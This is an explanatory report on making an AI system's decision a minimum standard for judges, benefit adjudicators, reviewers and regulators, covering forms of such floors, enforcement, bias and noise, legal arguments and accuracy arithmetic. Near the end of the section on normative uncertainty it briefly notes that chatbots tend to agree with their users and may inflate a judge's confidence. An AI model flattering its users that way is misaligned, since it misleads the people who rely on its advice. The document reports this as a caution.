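# AI output as a minimum standard for the decisions of judges, reviewers and regulators

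## What an AI minimum standard for officials is

An AI floor is a rule or practice under which an official's decision must be at least as good as what an AI system produced for the same case or class of cases. The benchmark output is the AI decision, score or reasoning that someone compares with the official's work. "Official" covers judges, benefit adjudicators, regulators, and the reviewers who advise journals and conferences on which papers to publish. The idea has become practical because a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read a case file and write a decision with reasons for very little money. An office that could never afford a second human opinion on every file can now get one from an AI system.

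In an invented case, a former warehouse worker claims a disability benefit for a back injury. The official refuses the claim because an examiner found the man fit for seated work. The file also holds a note in which his doctor writes that he cannot sit for more than twenty minutes at a time, but the official does not mention it in the decision letter. An AI system with the same file recommends paying the benefit and cites the note as its reason.

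These facts don't prove the AI right, because the doctor may have written the note before an operation that cured the man. But wrongful refusals are common enough to make the discrepancy worth checking. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports that nearly half of the 2022 denials in SNAP, the American food-aid programme, either rested on an incorrect human decision or came without proper notice. An AI minimum standard determines what the official owes the claimant, or the agency, once such a discrepancy exists.

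### Three forms

Under an outcome floor, the official must reach the same result as the AI unless they can justify a different one. Here the official must pay the benefit or show why refusal is right, for instance by pointing to a later examination in which the man sat comfortably for two hours. This shifts the burden of argument from the claimant, who would otherwise have to persuade the official, to the official, who has to persuade whoever enforces the floor.

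A reasons floor governs the official's reasoning, not the result. The official must address every material point the AI raised, so the refusal can stand as long as the official answers the doctor's note in the letter. This duty applies even when the official and the AI agree. If the AI had discussed the note and also recommended refusal, the official would still have to discuss it.

The standard then depends heavily on what counts as "material", because a language model can list forty points about a file as easily as four, and an official who must answer all forty has less time for the next claimant. Australian courts have faced a similar problem with ministers. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, recounts *Tickner v Chapman*, in which the judges held that a minister with a statutory duty to consider representations had to apply his own mind to them and could not rely on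 a summary. In a later immigration case, the submissions ran to more than 700 pages. Pasquale thinks it excessive to make a minister read every page, and would limit the duty to the core arguments that might decide the case. The doctor's note easily passes that test, because the ground for refusal disappears if the doctor is right.

*Tickner* also points out that an official could meet a reasons floor by asking a second AI to draft the answer to the first AI's point. The letter would then contain a paragraph on the note, although no person had thought about the note.

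A performance floor requires that, over many cases, the error rate of the official or the office be no higher than the AI's. Suppose auditors take 500 of last year's decisions, establish the right answer to each, and find that the officials erred in 60 and the AI in 40. The office fails because its error rate is 12 per cent and the AI's is 8 per cent. This doesn't directly help the man with the back injury, whose file the auditors may never have drawn. The office could also pass despite having wrongly refused his claim. A performance floor therefore protects claimants only as a group, and only where somebody can establish the right answers, which is difficult for many official decisions and perhaps impossible for some.

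### Enforcement

Floors of the same form can have different consequences for an official who falls short. The mildest is a comply-or-explain rule, under which the official may depart from the benchmark output but must record why. Some agencies already have a similar rule for overrides, which are human decisions that depart from the machine's recommendation. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) mentions agencies that require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override, including the child-welfare department of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose staff use a score when they decide which reports of neglect to investigate. The rule's effect depends on who reads the explanations. The man in the disability case would be no better off if the official could comply by ticking a box marked "all evidence considered".

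Another possibility is to review decisions later. A tribunal could treat the unanswered note as a ground of appeal, or an auditor could compare a batch of refusals with the AI's output at the end of the year. Martin and colleagues recommend that agencies regularly have people check a random sample of AI outputs, and an agency could sample its officials' decisions in the same way. Sanctions go further than review, with the tribunal annulling the decision, the agency disciplining the official, or the claimant collecting damages.

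Enforcement can also create an unwritten floor. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* describes a tool for unemployment appeals in Nevada that drafts a recommendation from the hearing transcript and the documents. A referee who agrees signs it. If the referee disagrees and revises it, the state's employment department investigates the discrepancy. No rule obliges the referee to follow the AI, but agreeing may take five minutes where writing a decision used to take hours, while disagreeing brings extra work and an investigation. In practice this comes close to an outcome floor. Whether it becomes one depends on how the department uses the investigations, since it could look for the AI's mistakes as well as the referee's. It has reason to look for the AI's, because disappointing accuracy prolonged the rollout of the system, which the department had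 been considering since summer 2024, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*.

### What an AI floor is not

In most official uses today, AI gives advice that the official may ignore. Arnold Ventures, which developed a widely used score for bail hearings, stresses that judges need not follow it. China's Supreme People's Court takes the same position on AI in general. *人工智能司法应用须守住人本底线* ("Judicial uses of AI must keep to a human-centred bottom line"; Chen and Xu, 2026) explains that the court allows AI results only as reference material, while the judge decides and bears the responsibility. When the AI's recommendation on the back injury is only advice, an official can read it, set it aside and write nothing about it, but doing so would breach an outcome or reasons floor.

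An AI floor also differs from a default, because it applies to a decision that an official makes. With a default, the AI's result takes effect if the official does nothing by some deadline, so the man might receive his benefit simply because nobody opened the file.

A floor also leaves the decision with the official. In full automation, which Martin and colleagues call auto-adjudication, the system settles the claim and no person reviews it. As a warning, they cite Michigan, where an automated system falsely accused thousands of people on unemployment benefit of fraud. Some governments rule out full automation for serious matters. Canada's federal directive, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises it, requires a human to make the final decision at the two highest levels of impact. A floor is compatible with such a rule, at least formally. But a strict outcome floor with heavy sanctions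 might leave the official with nothing to do but sign. That could be a legal problem in Britain and Australia, where courts can hear a challenge to a decision on the ground that the official relied too heavily on a machine and failed to exercise discretion. Pasquale notes that American law has no such doctrine.

Finally, a floor differs from a ceiling, which would limit what the official may do beyond the AI's output. Under a floor, the official remains free to phone the doctor, order a new examination or notice a second benefit that the AI overlooked. The distinction is less clear when a rule equates quality with a particular result. If the AI recommends refusal and the official wants to pay, an outcome floor requires the official to justify paying, which looks very much like a ceiling to the claimant. A legislator who only wanted to protect claimants could make the floor one-sided, so that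 an official must justify a refusal where the AI would pay but may pay freely where the AI would refuse. *AllotNet* (2026), which presents a model for allocating humanitarian aid, applies a one-sided rule of this sort to the machine, under which the system may queue cases for human review but may not reject anybody on its own.

### Scoring formulas and language models

Two quite different technologies can supply the benchmark output, and the older is the scoring formula. Criminal courts use formulas called risk assessment instruments, which turn facts about a defendant into a score for the chance of reoffending or missing court. One of these, COMPAS, predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years, and American judges have used it in bail and sentencing. Agencies use related methods outside the courts. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026), a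 study of the lists in which American agencies disclose their AI, found many systems that score, rank, match or flag cases. Some only sort files for quick decision or for scrutiny, but this sorting affects outcomes before anyone looks at a file.

A scoring formula could hardly have produced the disability example. It might take the man's age, diagnosis and months out of work and return a 70 per cent chance that he qualifies. It would count the doctor's remark about sitting only if the designers had provided a field for it and a clerk had filled it in. A score also contains no argument for the official to answer, so it cannot support a reasons floor. Even for an outcome floor, someone has to decide whether 70 per cent means "pay", which is a policy choice. Bail scores also predict only one or two events, while the judge must weigh other things that the formula leaves out.

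A language model can serve for all three forms because it takes in the whole file, including the note, and writes out reasons. Its weakness is in those reasons. Pasquale describes such systems as good at imitating the wording of similar past rulings, and worries that busy referees will rubber-stamp the plausible rationales they produce. A model can also invent facts. Staff of two American federal judges used generative AI to draft orders that misquoted state law and named people who did not appear in the case. A reasons floor therefore needs to let the official reject a false point quickly. If the model relies on a doctor's note that isn't in the file, one sentence saying so should be enough.

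### Bias and noise

"At least as good" requires some idea of what makes decisions bad, and a group of decisions can go wrong in two separate ways. Bias is error in one direction. Noise is variation in how the same case is decided by different officials, or by the same official on different days. The single refusal in the example could come from either. If the whole office habitually gives little weight to notes from family doctors, the refusal reflects bias. If the official at the next desk would have read the note and paid, it reflects noise.

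A little arithmetic shows why the distinction matters for a performance floor. Say the law entitles the man to $500 a month. In one office three officials assess his claim separately and all award $400. They have a bias of minus $100 and no noise. In another office the three award $400, $500 and $600, which is right on average but noisy. Statisticians often combine the two as follows:

average squared error = bias² + variance

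Variance, the average squared distance of the awards from their own mean, measures the noise. The first office scores 10,000 and the second about 6,700. An AI that awards $450 every time scores 2,500, which beats both offices, yet it underpays everyone in the man's position. A minimum standard based on this score would push both offices toward the AI, and either could meet it by copying the AI's figure and underpaying everyone too. If a whole country uses one model as the benchmark, it has no second model whose opposite error might offset the first one's bias.

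Peer review offers a real example of the pattern. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, where people rated AI reviews as more thorough than human ones, and their ratings of the human reviews varied more. Differences among the raters may explain part of that variation. The newsletter Scalene quotes another comparison, of five language models with human reviewers, in which the models' own ratings of papers varied less than the humans' (less noise) but leaned towards the positive (more bias).

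### The usual arrangement, and its reversal

Most law on government AI has a human check the machine, which is the opposite of an AI floor. The European Union's AI Act is typical. According to *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), the people who oversee a system under the Act should know about their own automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or its failure to flag a problem, even when other available evidence shows the machine is wrong. They should also override the system when necessary and be able to stop it. In the back injury example, the AI would draft the decision and the official would look for the missing note.

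Green doubts that people can effectively oversee government algorithms. He collected 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that provide for such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human involvement. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a nominal human sign-off. Discretion does little good if people use it at the wrong moments, and Green's evidence suggests that they do. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates, and judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. None of the documents defines "meaningful" oversight, and in experiments, explanations of the machine's advice sometimes made people trust it more even when it was wrong.

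He also complains about how responsibility was assigned. After Detroit police arrested an innocent man based on a faulty face-recognition match, the police chief and the vendors blamed the investigators. But the department's leadership had adopted the system, which the chief himself admitted gave wrong answers 96 per cent of the time.

Green's evidence that humans check machines badly only partly supports having machines check humans. An official who considers departing from an outcome floor has to tell good machine output from bad, the task at which Green finds people unreliable. He argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. A reasons floor requires less of the official, who can look in the file and see whether the note exists and what the doctor wrote. A performance floor avoids the problem if officials never see the AI's answers while they decide. Green's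 evidence comes largely from predictive scores and older automated systems, so it is a weaker guide to how officials treat a written argument from a current language model.

One of Green's arguments does help the case for a floor. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS at sentencing provided that the score did not determine the sentence, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one anyway. Green replies that a tool can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so a tool that never changes any is useless. An AI floor at least makes this influence explicit. Green's remedy would also apply to a floor. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing, with experimental evidence that people and the algorithm together make better decisions, and then obtain public approval. For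 a floor, the relevant experiment would compare officials who work under it with officials who do not.

A recent Australian proposal keeps humans as the standard but removes them from individual decisions. Tarre (2026), in *Doctor unveils AI governance test for human parity*, reports on a paper by Andrew Rochford, a doctor and broadcaster who founded a technology firm. An organisation would draw a statistical sample of its AI's decisions and give the same cases to qualified professionals, who would judge them without seeing the AI's answers. Each class of decision would get one score, based on the agreement between the AI and the professionals. If the AI repeatedly diverged from the professionals in a class, humans would take back those decisions while someone looked for the cause. The proposal comes amid a dispute over an algorithm that helps set aged-care entitlements in Australia. Critics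 see no clear evidence that the algorithm reaches the conclusions a qualified assessor would.

This reverses the AI floor by making human judgment the minimum standard for the AI. In the disability case, if the blinded experts also overlook the doctor's note, the AI is marked down for having read it. Measuring agreement with experts therefore cannot show that an AI is better than they are. A performance floor would have the opposite problem if "error" came to mean disagreement with the AI, because an official who rightly set aside an outdated note would count as wrong. The sampling method is still worth borrowing, as is Rochford's suggestion that disagreement among the experts may be a sign of unclear criteria. Where the judgments of officials and experts vary widely, the agency may need a clearer rule before it needs a benchmark.

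### Who has proposed an AI floor

Explicit proposals are rare. The clearest, *The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018), concerns private accidents. In negligence law, a court asks whether the defendant behaved as a reasonable person would have. Abbott argues that once computers are safer than people and can practically take their place, the court should ask what a computer would have done. A driver who hit a pedestrian would then be liable if a self-driving car would have avoided the collision, however careful the driver had been by human standards. People could still drive, but at their own risk. As computers improved, human defendants would in effect become strictly liable, meaning liable without any fault in the ordinary sense.

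In this report's terms, this is an outcome floor enforced by damages. It is harder to apply to officials because a collision is obvious, while someone wrongly refused a benefit may never learn of the mistake. Abbott also applies the standard only once the computer is safer than people. The equivalent condition for public decisions is that the AI decides better than the official, and whether it does is disputed.

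Nobody seems to have explicitly proposed AI output as a minimum standard for judges, reviewers and regulators, though parts of the idea are in circulation. *A Right to a Better Decision* (*The Regulatory Review*, 2024), in which Cary Coglianese discusses the work of Aziz Huq, gives a reason for such a standard, because if machines decide better, that counts against a right to a worse decision by a human. Some Chinese courts have software that alerts judges when they deviate from its recommendations, and the US Social Security Administration has a program that checks draft decisions for errors. In practice, both come close to a minimum standard, but neither has a stated rule that the human decision must be at least as good as the machine's.

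The closest legal parallel to a reasons floor is the older requirement that American agencies invite public comments when they make regulations and respond to the significant ones. A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment argues that an agency fails in its duty to deliberate if it rubber-stamps a course of action that a language model chose. A reasons floor would in effect add an AI to the commenters. But members of the public spend time on their comments and usually have something at stake, while an agency can have a language model generate any number of objections to any decision.

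## The argument that people are owed a decision at least as good as the machine's

Legal scholars have supplied most of the parts of an argument for an AI floor on officials. The argument has four premises:

1. The state owes the people under its power a decision of a certain quality, whether or not a human makes it.
2. For some tasks, an AI system produces a better decision than the official would.
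3. The official can obtain the AI's decision cheaply before deciding.
4. It is possible to settle in advance what counts as better.

The conclusion is that an official who does worse than the AI, without a good reason, wrongs the person affected. The man with the back injury could then complain both that the refusal was mistaken and that the official had an easy way to catch the mistake and owed it to him to use it.

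### Where the premises come from

European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examined possible justifications for such a right: that humans are more accurate across a population, that people need a human decision-maker in order to take part and hear reasons, that machine decisions are too poorly reasoned or too little tailored to the individual, and that they harm society. He concluded that none of these justifies a general right to a human decision. He instead favored a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court.

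In statistics, a score is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the claimants given a 70 per cent chance of qualifying do qualify. Huq's use of the term also requires the machine to respect due process, privacy and equality. He limits the proposal to decisions that governments make in large numbers and for which they have enough past data to make good predictions. This includes welfare claims and the predictive parts of bail and sentencing decisions, but excludes many civil and criminal trials.

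Huq gives one example that favors the machine's decisions and one that favors human review. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes. The human choices that followed were right far less often. In Arkansas, Catherine Taylor lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the error came to light only when one official took the trouble to look. For cases like hers, Huq proposes repairing the tool, which also helps every later applicant.

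Cary Coglianese calls Huq's position a "right to a better decision." Writing in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese accepts that machines may do worse in one-off situations and in fundamental choices about values, but expects them to make fewer errors overall in most other decisions. Coglianese thinks people may one day demand a right to a machine's decision, and that until then agencies should test their tools before use and audit them repeatedly.

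Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, proposed comparing machines with people by their results, regardless of the process that produced them. In his test, a program and, say, ten average human performers carry out the same ten tasks. Where nobody can measure success objectively, a panel of experts rates all the work without knowing which is the program's. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average performer. It need not match the best, because the court or company could not have hired only the best. The standard depends on the job, so a program proposed for the Supreme Court would have to match experienced appellate judges.

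For legal questions, Volokh would have the panel rate how persuasive each opinion is because, he argues, experts who are persuaded by an opinion have concluded that its result is correct. He would first have AI systems draft opinions for judges, and if judges consistently adopted the drafts, he would let the AI decide.

Volokh's test is lenient towards machines but severe when an agency applies it in reverse to people. Suppose an AI system just passes by doing as well as the median referee in an office of forty. If the agency then makes the system's work the minimum standard, about twenty referees fall short.

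Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer who argues before the US Supreme Court, has tested the idea informally. In June 2024 he gave Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model, the briefs in every case that the Court had decided on the merits so far that term. Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 for SCOTUS?* (2024) quotes his verdict that it was "fully capable of acting as a Supreme Court Justice right now". A year later he had a newer Claude model answer the questions that the justices had asked him in a real case, *Williams v. Reed*. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) reports that many of the answers sounded plausible, though the model sometimes missed the point of a question and the recording needed a lot of editing. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports that Justice Alito, apparently aware of Unikowsky's work, interrupted an argument about arbitration to ask him whether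 the Court should let Claude decide the case.

Unikowsky left law professors to devise a proper test of whether AI decides ordinary cases as accurately as a middling judge. His own trials can't establish that, because he assessed the AI's answers himself and did not compare them, blind, with the work of several judges. In *There is no free benchmark*, Guha, Zhang and colleagues complain that there is little information even on how widely marketed legal AI tools perform.

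### From better machines to a floor under humans

None of these writers asks officials to match a machine. Huq wants a flawed tool replaced by a better one, and Volokh would have the AI judge rather than only draft. If the AI decides better, it seems roundabout to keep a fallible official and require that official to be as good as the AI.

A floor has an advantage over replacement if officials can tell, at least some of the time, when the AI is wrong. Take again the invented audit of 500 decisions, in which the officials erred in 60 and the AI in 40. Suppose that in 15 cases both were wrong. The officials alone were then wrong in 45 cases and the AI alone in 25. Since every decision was either to pay or to refuse, they disagreed in 70. The number of errors under each arrangement would be:

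| Arrangement | Errors in 500 decisions |
|---|---|
| Officials decide without the AI | 60 |
| The AI decides alone | 40 |
| Officials see the AI's answer and settle every disagreement correctly | 15 |
| Officials see the AI's answer and settle disagreements by tossing a coin | 50 on average |

Using AI output as a minimum standard is therefore better than replacing officials with AI only if officials handle their disagreements with the AI well, and Green's evidence on overrides gives reason to doubt that they do. A legislature may still want humans to decide for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In that case, a minimum standard could reduce what claimants lose by having humans decide.

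The same figures show that an average is a weak guide to one person's case. When the AI and an official disagree, the AI is right 45 times out of 70, or about 64 per cent. That gives the official good reason to look at the file again but poor reason to simply adopt the AI's answer, because an official who always did so would turn 25 correct decisions into wrong ones.

Even if the state owes claimants a decision of a certain quality, and the AI's decision is better than the official's, it doesn't follow that the state owes them a decision as good as the AI's. An official's error rate of 12 per cent might satisfy the duty even if the AI's is 8 per cent. The argument needs the further premise that the quality owed rises as better methods become cheaply available.

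Negligence law contains something like that premise. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case, two barges sank in a storm while under tow. Radio weather reports would have warned the tugs' masters, but the tugs had no working receivers. The court held the tugs' owner liable even though most tug owners had not adopted radios. It reasoned that a whole trade can be too slow to take up a cheap and useful device. Abbott's proposal would go further and compare the defendant's conduct with what a computer would have done.

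The difference between those two rules matters for officials. The tug owner was at fault for sending out tugs without a radio. A master who had heard the forecast and had sensible grounds for sailing on would have been in a much stronger position. For the benefits office, the radio case supports a duty to obtain the AI's reading of the file and take it seriously, which is close to a reasons floor. Under Abbott's rule, the official would be at fault for any error the AI would have avoided, however carefully the official had worked. It is hard to see why the official should take the blame when the agency chose the staffing, the deadlines and the software.

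Tort law is an awkward model for public decisions. American judges are immune from claims for damages over their judicial acts, so the analogy can support a duty without supplying a remedy. An AI opinion may also have drawbacks beyond its price. In *Ross v. United States* (2025), a judge of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals used ChatGPT to test his intuitions about what is common knowledge. *Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026) reports that a colleague approved but also described how a court's confidential deliberations might leak through such a tool before the decision. An agency can reduce that risk by running a model on its own computers, at some expense.

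Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that once machine diagnosis is demonstrably superior, existing malpractice law will make it the standard of care. Doctors would then come under strong pressure to leave diagnosis to the machine. Over time, the records used to build later systems would consist largely of machine diagnoses, which doctors could not easily audit. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau propose changing the liability rules to keep doctors meaningfully involved.

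The same concern applies to officials. If every referee follows the benchmark output, after some years there will be no independent human decisions to check it against. So the legal analogy that best supports a minimum standard also gives a reason to design that standard so that officials keep forming their own views.

### Dignity and legitimacy

Many people will reject the first premise because they want a human to decide even if the human decides worse. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat describes a panel at which Frank Pasquale said an AI cannot appreciate the gravity of sentencing a person. Lat also mentions research suggesting that people see human judges as fairer than AI ones.

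Huq replies that an encounter with an official can be humiliating. In a crowded welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger quickly ranks the person and airs their failings, perhaps out of dislike. An impersonal machine might damage that person's dignity less. He also suspects that people's wish for a human decision-maker is partly habit, and that the next generation may not share it. Coglianese adds the example of eBay, whose automated dispute tool apparently works so well that customers who use it are more inclined to return than those who never had a dispute. This is weak support for machine adjudication in general, because defendants can't go elsewhere as eBay's customers can.

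Consent would answer part of the objection. Lat, who was about to contest a traffic ticket in court, would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot". He suggests trying one in minor cases where the parties agree and can appeal to a human judge. Under a floor, an agency could similarly let claimants decide whether it prepares a benchmark output for their case.

The objection has less force against a floor than against AI judges, because the claimant still gets a human decision-maker. But it still has some force, because a referee might listen to the man with the back injury for an hour, believe him, and then sign the AI's refusal for fear of the investigation that departing from it would bring.

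A deeper form of the objection holds that the quality of a decision can't be separated from the way someone reached it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, points out that in many legal cases nobody knows the right outcome beforehand, and there may be several defensible outcomes or none. The eventual outcome is then right partly because it came from a defensible process, in which a judge decided on the basis of reasons.

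Huq can accept some of this, because he counts due process as part of a good decision. But the more of the process one counts as quality, the less sense it makes to call an AI's draft "better" than an official's decision, since the draft hasn't been through the process. The comparison is still useful for the parts of a decision that can be right or wrong whoever makes it. One doesn't need a theory of legitimacy to say that a refusal letter that overlooks the doctor's note is worse than one that deals with it.

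### Whether a prediction can be a better decision

Ebrahimi Afrouzi mainly argues against the premise that AI output can be better than a judge's decision. This objection would apply even if the AI predicted word for word what a good judge would write.

The argument uses an imaginary "syntax monster" that knows every statistical regularity in every legal text and can therefore predict any ruling exactly. A court hands its cases over to the monster, which rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. Tom asks why. The true explanation is that certain patterns of characters in earlier documents made this pattern likely, but that doesn't answer his question at all, because he wanted to know what justifies making him pay. The monster could replace an economist who forecasts the market, since such forecasts rest on correlations anyway, but it cannot replace a judge, whose ruling has to rest on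 reasons meant to justify it.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks that AI systems are in the same position as long as they work by correlation, however good they become. Volokh had anticipated this objection and asked only that the AI state reasons that support the result, whether or not they led to it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi considers that too little, because a bystander could also think up a justification for a ruling after it was made. A human judge could fix the problem by considering the whole case afresh, but then the AI's ruling would be redundant.

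One weakness of the argument is its claim about what an AI's decision is "really" based on, because human judgment also depends on a lower-level process, the activity of brain cells. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that a judge's conscious reasoning can't be reduced to the brain processes underneath it, whereas an algorithm works at no higher level than statistical calculation. A defender of AI could reply that this assumes what it needs to prove about a language model that writes out an argument, tests it and changes its answer as a result. The model's calculations might relate to its argument roughly as a judge's brain activity relates to the judge's reasoning. Whether they do is an open philosophical question, but the case for a minimum standard can be made without settling it.

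That is because the official still gives the decision under a floor. Suppose the AI points to the doctor's note, and the official reads it, finds it convincing and pays the benefit. The official pays because the man can't sit for long, which is a good reason, and it doesn't matter how the AI came to mention the note. The AI isn't redundant either, because the official would have missed the note without it. The objection does succeed against an official who pays, or refuses, only because the AI would have done so. An outcome floor with heavy penalties would produce many such decisions, and a claimant who asked why would get an answer no better than Tom's.

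A more practical reason to doubt that AI output is better is that writing an opinion is only the last part of a judge's work. Before that, the judge has questioned witnesses, watched them answer, decided which facts matter and gone back and forth between the facts and the law. An AI that receives the transcript depends on the questions that people thought to ask. It may write the better opinion on that record even though a judge in the room would have noticed that the record was incomplete. This is a serious limit in a contested trial, but a small one where the official also works only from papers, as in many benefit claims. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) argues more broadly that people who use human failings to justify machine decisions overlook the emotional and moral side of judging people.

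People who demand better explanations from machines must also consider how well humans explain their own decisions. Huq observes that officials often give no reasons, for instance when the police stop someone in the street or the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. Cox, who is otherwise critical of the case for machines, concedes that even a conscientious judge's opinion may not give the actual reasons for the decision.

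Cox's example is an invented lawsuit. A driverless car is heading out of control towards a crowded junction. Turner, a security researcher, hacks into it and makes it swerve right, which saves the crowd but injures a cyclist, Primo. When Primo sues, the judge is evenly torn between two theories. Under one, the need to save the public is a complete defence. Under the other, it is no defence if the defendant used the victim merely as a means of saving others. Under either theory, the opposite ruling would be an obvious and serious mistake.

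A judge who has no reason to prefer either theory may rationally toss a coin. But an opinion that admitted this would be wrong under both theories, because both hold that the case has a clear answer. So the judge tosses the coin and writes an ordinary opinion for the side that won the toss. According to Cox, the same thing happens with more respectable tie-breakers, such as asking which party could better bear the loss.

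This concession weakens the claim that only humans can give candid explanations. It weakens Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument less, because a judge who hesitates between two theories of necessity is at least thinking about what would justify the ruling. It also means that, under a comply-or-explain rule, the explanations on file will show whether an official could justify departing from the AI, but may be a poor guide to why the official did so.

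### Uncertainty about what "better" means

Cox's own objection is to the premise that someone can settle in advance what counts as better. It rests on normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do that remains even when all the facts are clear. This differs from disagreement, because a judge sitting alone can have it. It also differs from the engineers' problem of getting a machine to do what they want, because engineers who solve that problem may still not know what they ought to want.

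Cox argues that it is irrational to choose the most plausible theory and build it into the machine, as is usually done, because this ignores what the other theories imply about how bad a mistake would be. Suppose everyone in the back injury case now accepts the doctor's note. The man could do seated work, but only for an employer who let him lie down several times a day, and hardly any would. The statute pays people who are "unable to work". He can perform the tasks, so he is able to work on a strict reading, but on a practical reading he is unable to because nobody would keep him in a job.

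The official thinks the strict reading 90 per cent likely to be correct. If it is, paying him is a minor mistake that costs the agency some money. If the practical reading is correct, refusing him is a grave mistake that leaves a disabled man without an income. Let the minor mistake count as 1 and the grave one as 20:

| | Strict reading correct (90%) | Practical reading correct (10%) | Expected cost |
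|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Refuse | 0 | 20 | 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 |

The official thinks the law probably requires refusal, but paying has the lower expected cost. An AI built on the strict reading would always recommend refusal. Under an outcome floor, the official would have to defend the payment, and under a performance floor, an auditor who used the same reading would record it as an error. The official would be judged worse than the AI for considering a risk that its designers had left out.

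Cox gives another example that doesn't depend on the size of the stakes. Suppose the more plausible theory allows a judgment for either side, while the less plausible one allows only a judgment for the plaintiff. Both theories then allow a ruling for the plaintiff. A machine that follows only the more plausible theory may rule for the defendant and risk error for no benefit.

The numbers in the table are open to challenge. If the grave mistake counted as 5 instead of 20, refusing would have an expected cost of 0.5 and would be the better choice. Cox admits that competing theories may have no common scale for comparing their mistakes, and that nobody has a general solution. Many lawyers would say that an official who is 90 per cent sure what the statute means should apply it, since the legislature has already weighed the consequences. Cox would answer that this is itself a theory of what officials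 ought to do, and that one can be uncertain about it too. The theory is still attractive for an office that decides thousands of claims, because claimants have an interest in equal treatment and can appeal if the office has misread the law.

The objection is therefore strongest where the law leaves a real choice open, and it hardly applies to questions such as whether a claim arrived before the deadline. Cox wants agencies and courts to consider "scope of choice", meaning how much they decide at once. Building one interpretation of the law into a machine decides thousands of cases at once. That can be sensible for driving, where there is no time to deliberate, but courts exist partly to work through hard cases one at a time.

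The problem also doesn't affect every kind of AI equally. Cox's criticism is aimed at machines with a fixed objective. Engineers have also worked on systems designed to be uncertain about what people want, which act cautiously and ask questions. Cox thinks that language models could help judges by pointing out flaws in their reasoning and principles that conflict. In the disability case, a benchmark output of that kind might set out both readings, the result that follows from each, and how much the man would lose from a wrongful refusal. A reasons floor could require the official to answer those points without fixing the result in advance. However, Cox warns that chatbots tend to agree with their users, which could leave a judge more confident than the arguments justify.

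## Measuring decisions whose outcomes can be checked

How much an AI minimum standard could improve decisions depends partly on whether the AI and the official get the same cases wrong. In an invented example, an AI decides 90 per cent of a set of yes-or-no claims correctly, and an official decides 85 per cent of the same claims correctly. Their errors are independent, so the official is still right in 85 per cent of the claims that the AI gets wrong.

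| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Official right | 76.5% | 8.5% |
| Official wrong | 13.5% | 1.5% |

The official and the AI disagree on 22 per cent of the claims, and the official is right in disagreements that make up 8.5 per cent of all claims. Requiring the official to agree with the AI would raise accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, but it would also replace those correct decisions with wrong ones.

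"At least as good as the AI" could instead mean that the official never does worse than the AI on any single claim. An official who met this standard and kept every correct override would be wrong only where both err, and so would be right in 98.5 per cent of claims. An agency could not enforce this standard without someone who knew who was right in each disagreement, and it could then let that person decide the claims.

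Most officials would land somewhere lower. If they start from the AI's answers and override some of them, then:

accuracy = 90% + correct overrides − wrong overrides

An official who never gives way overrides the AI correctly in 8.5 per cent of cases and wrongly in 13.5 per cent, which brings accuracy back to 85 per cent. If the official instead reconsiders each disagreement, and stands firm in 6 of the 8.5 points but only 3 of the 13.5, accuracy is 93 per cent. Overrides improve on the AI's accuracy only if more than half of them are right, and an official who never gives way is right in just 39 per cent of disagreements.

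### Shared errors and private facts

Independence is a generous assumption, because a misleading medical report can fool an AI and an official alike. In the invented audit of 500 benefit decisions, both were wrong in 15 cases, where independent errors would have produced about 5. Keeping the 90 and 85 per cent fixed, the potential gain from overrides shrinks as the shared errors increase:

| Both wrong | They disagree | Official right in a disagreement | Accuracy if every disagreement is settled correctly |
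|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (independent) | 22% | 8.5% | 98.5% |
| 5% | 15% | 5% | 95% |
| 10% | 5% | 0% | 90% |

In the last row, the official is wrong whenever the AI is wrong, so every override is a mistake and the agency could forbid overrides without losing any correct decisions.

Facts that only the official can see have the opposite effect. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, divides the influences on a judge that the formula leaves out into informative ones, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and noise, such as the judge's tiredness or a defendant's manner in court.

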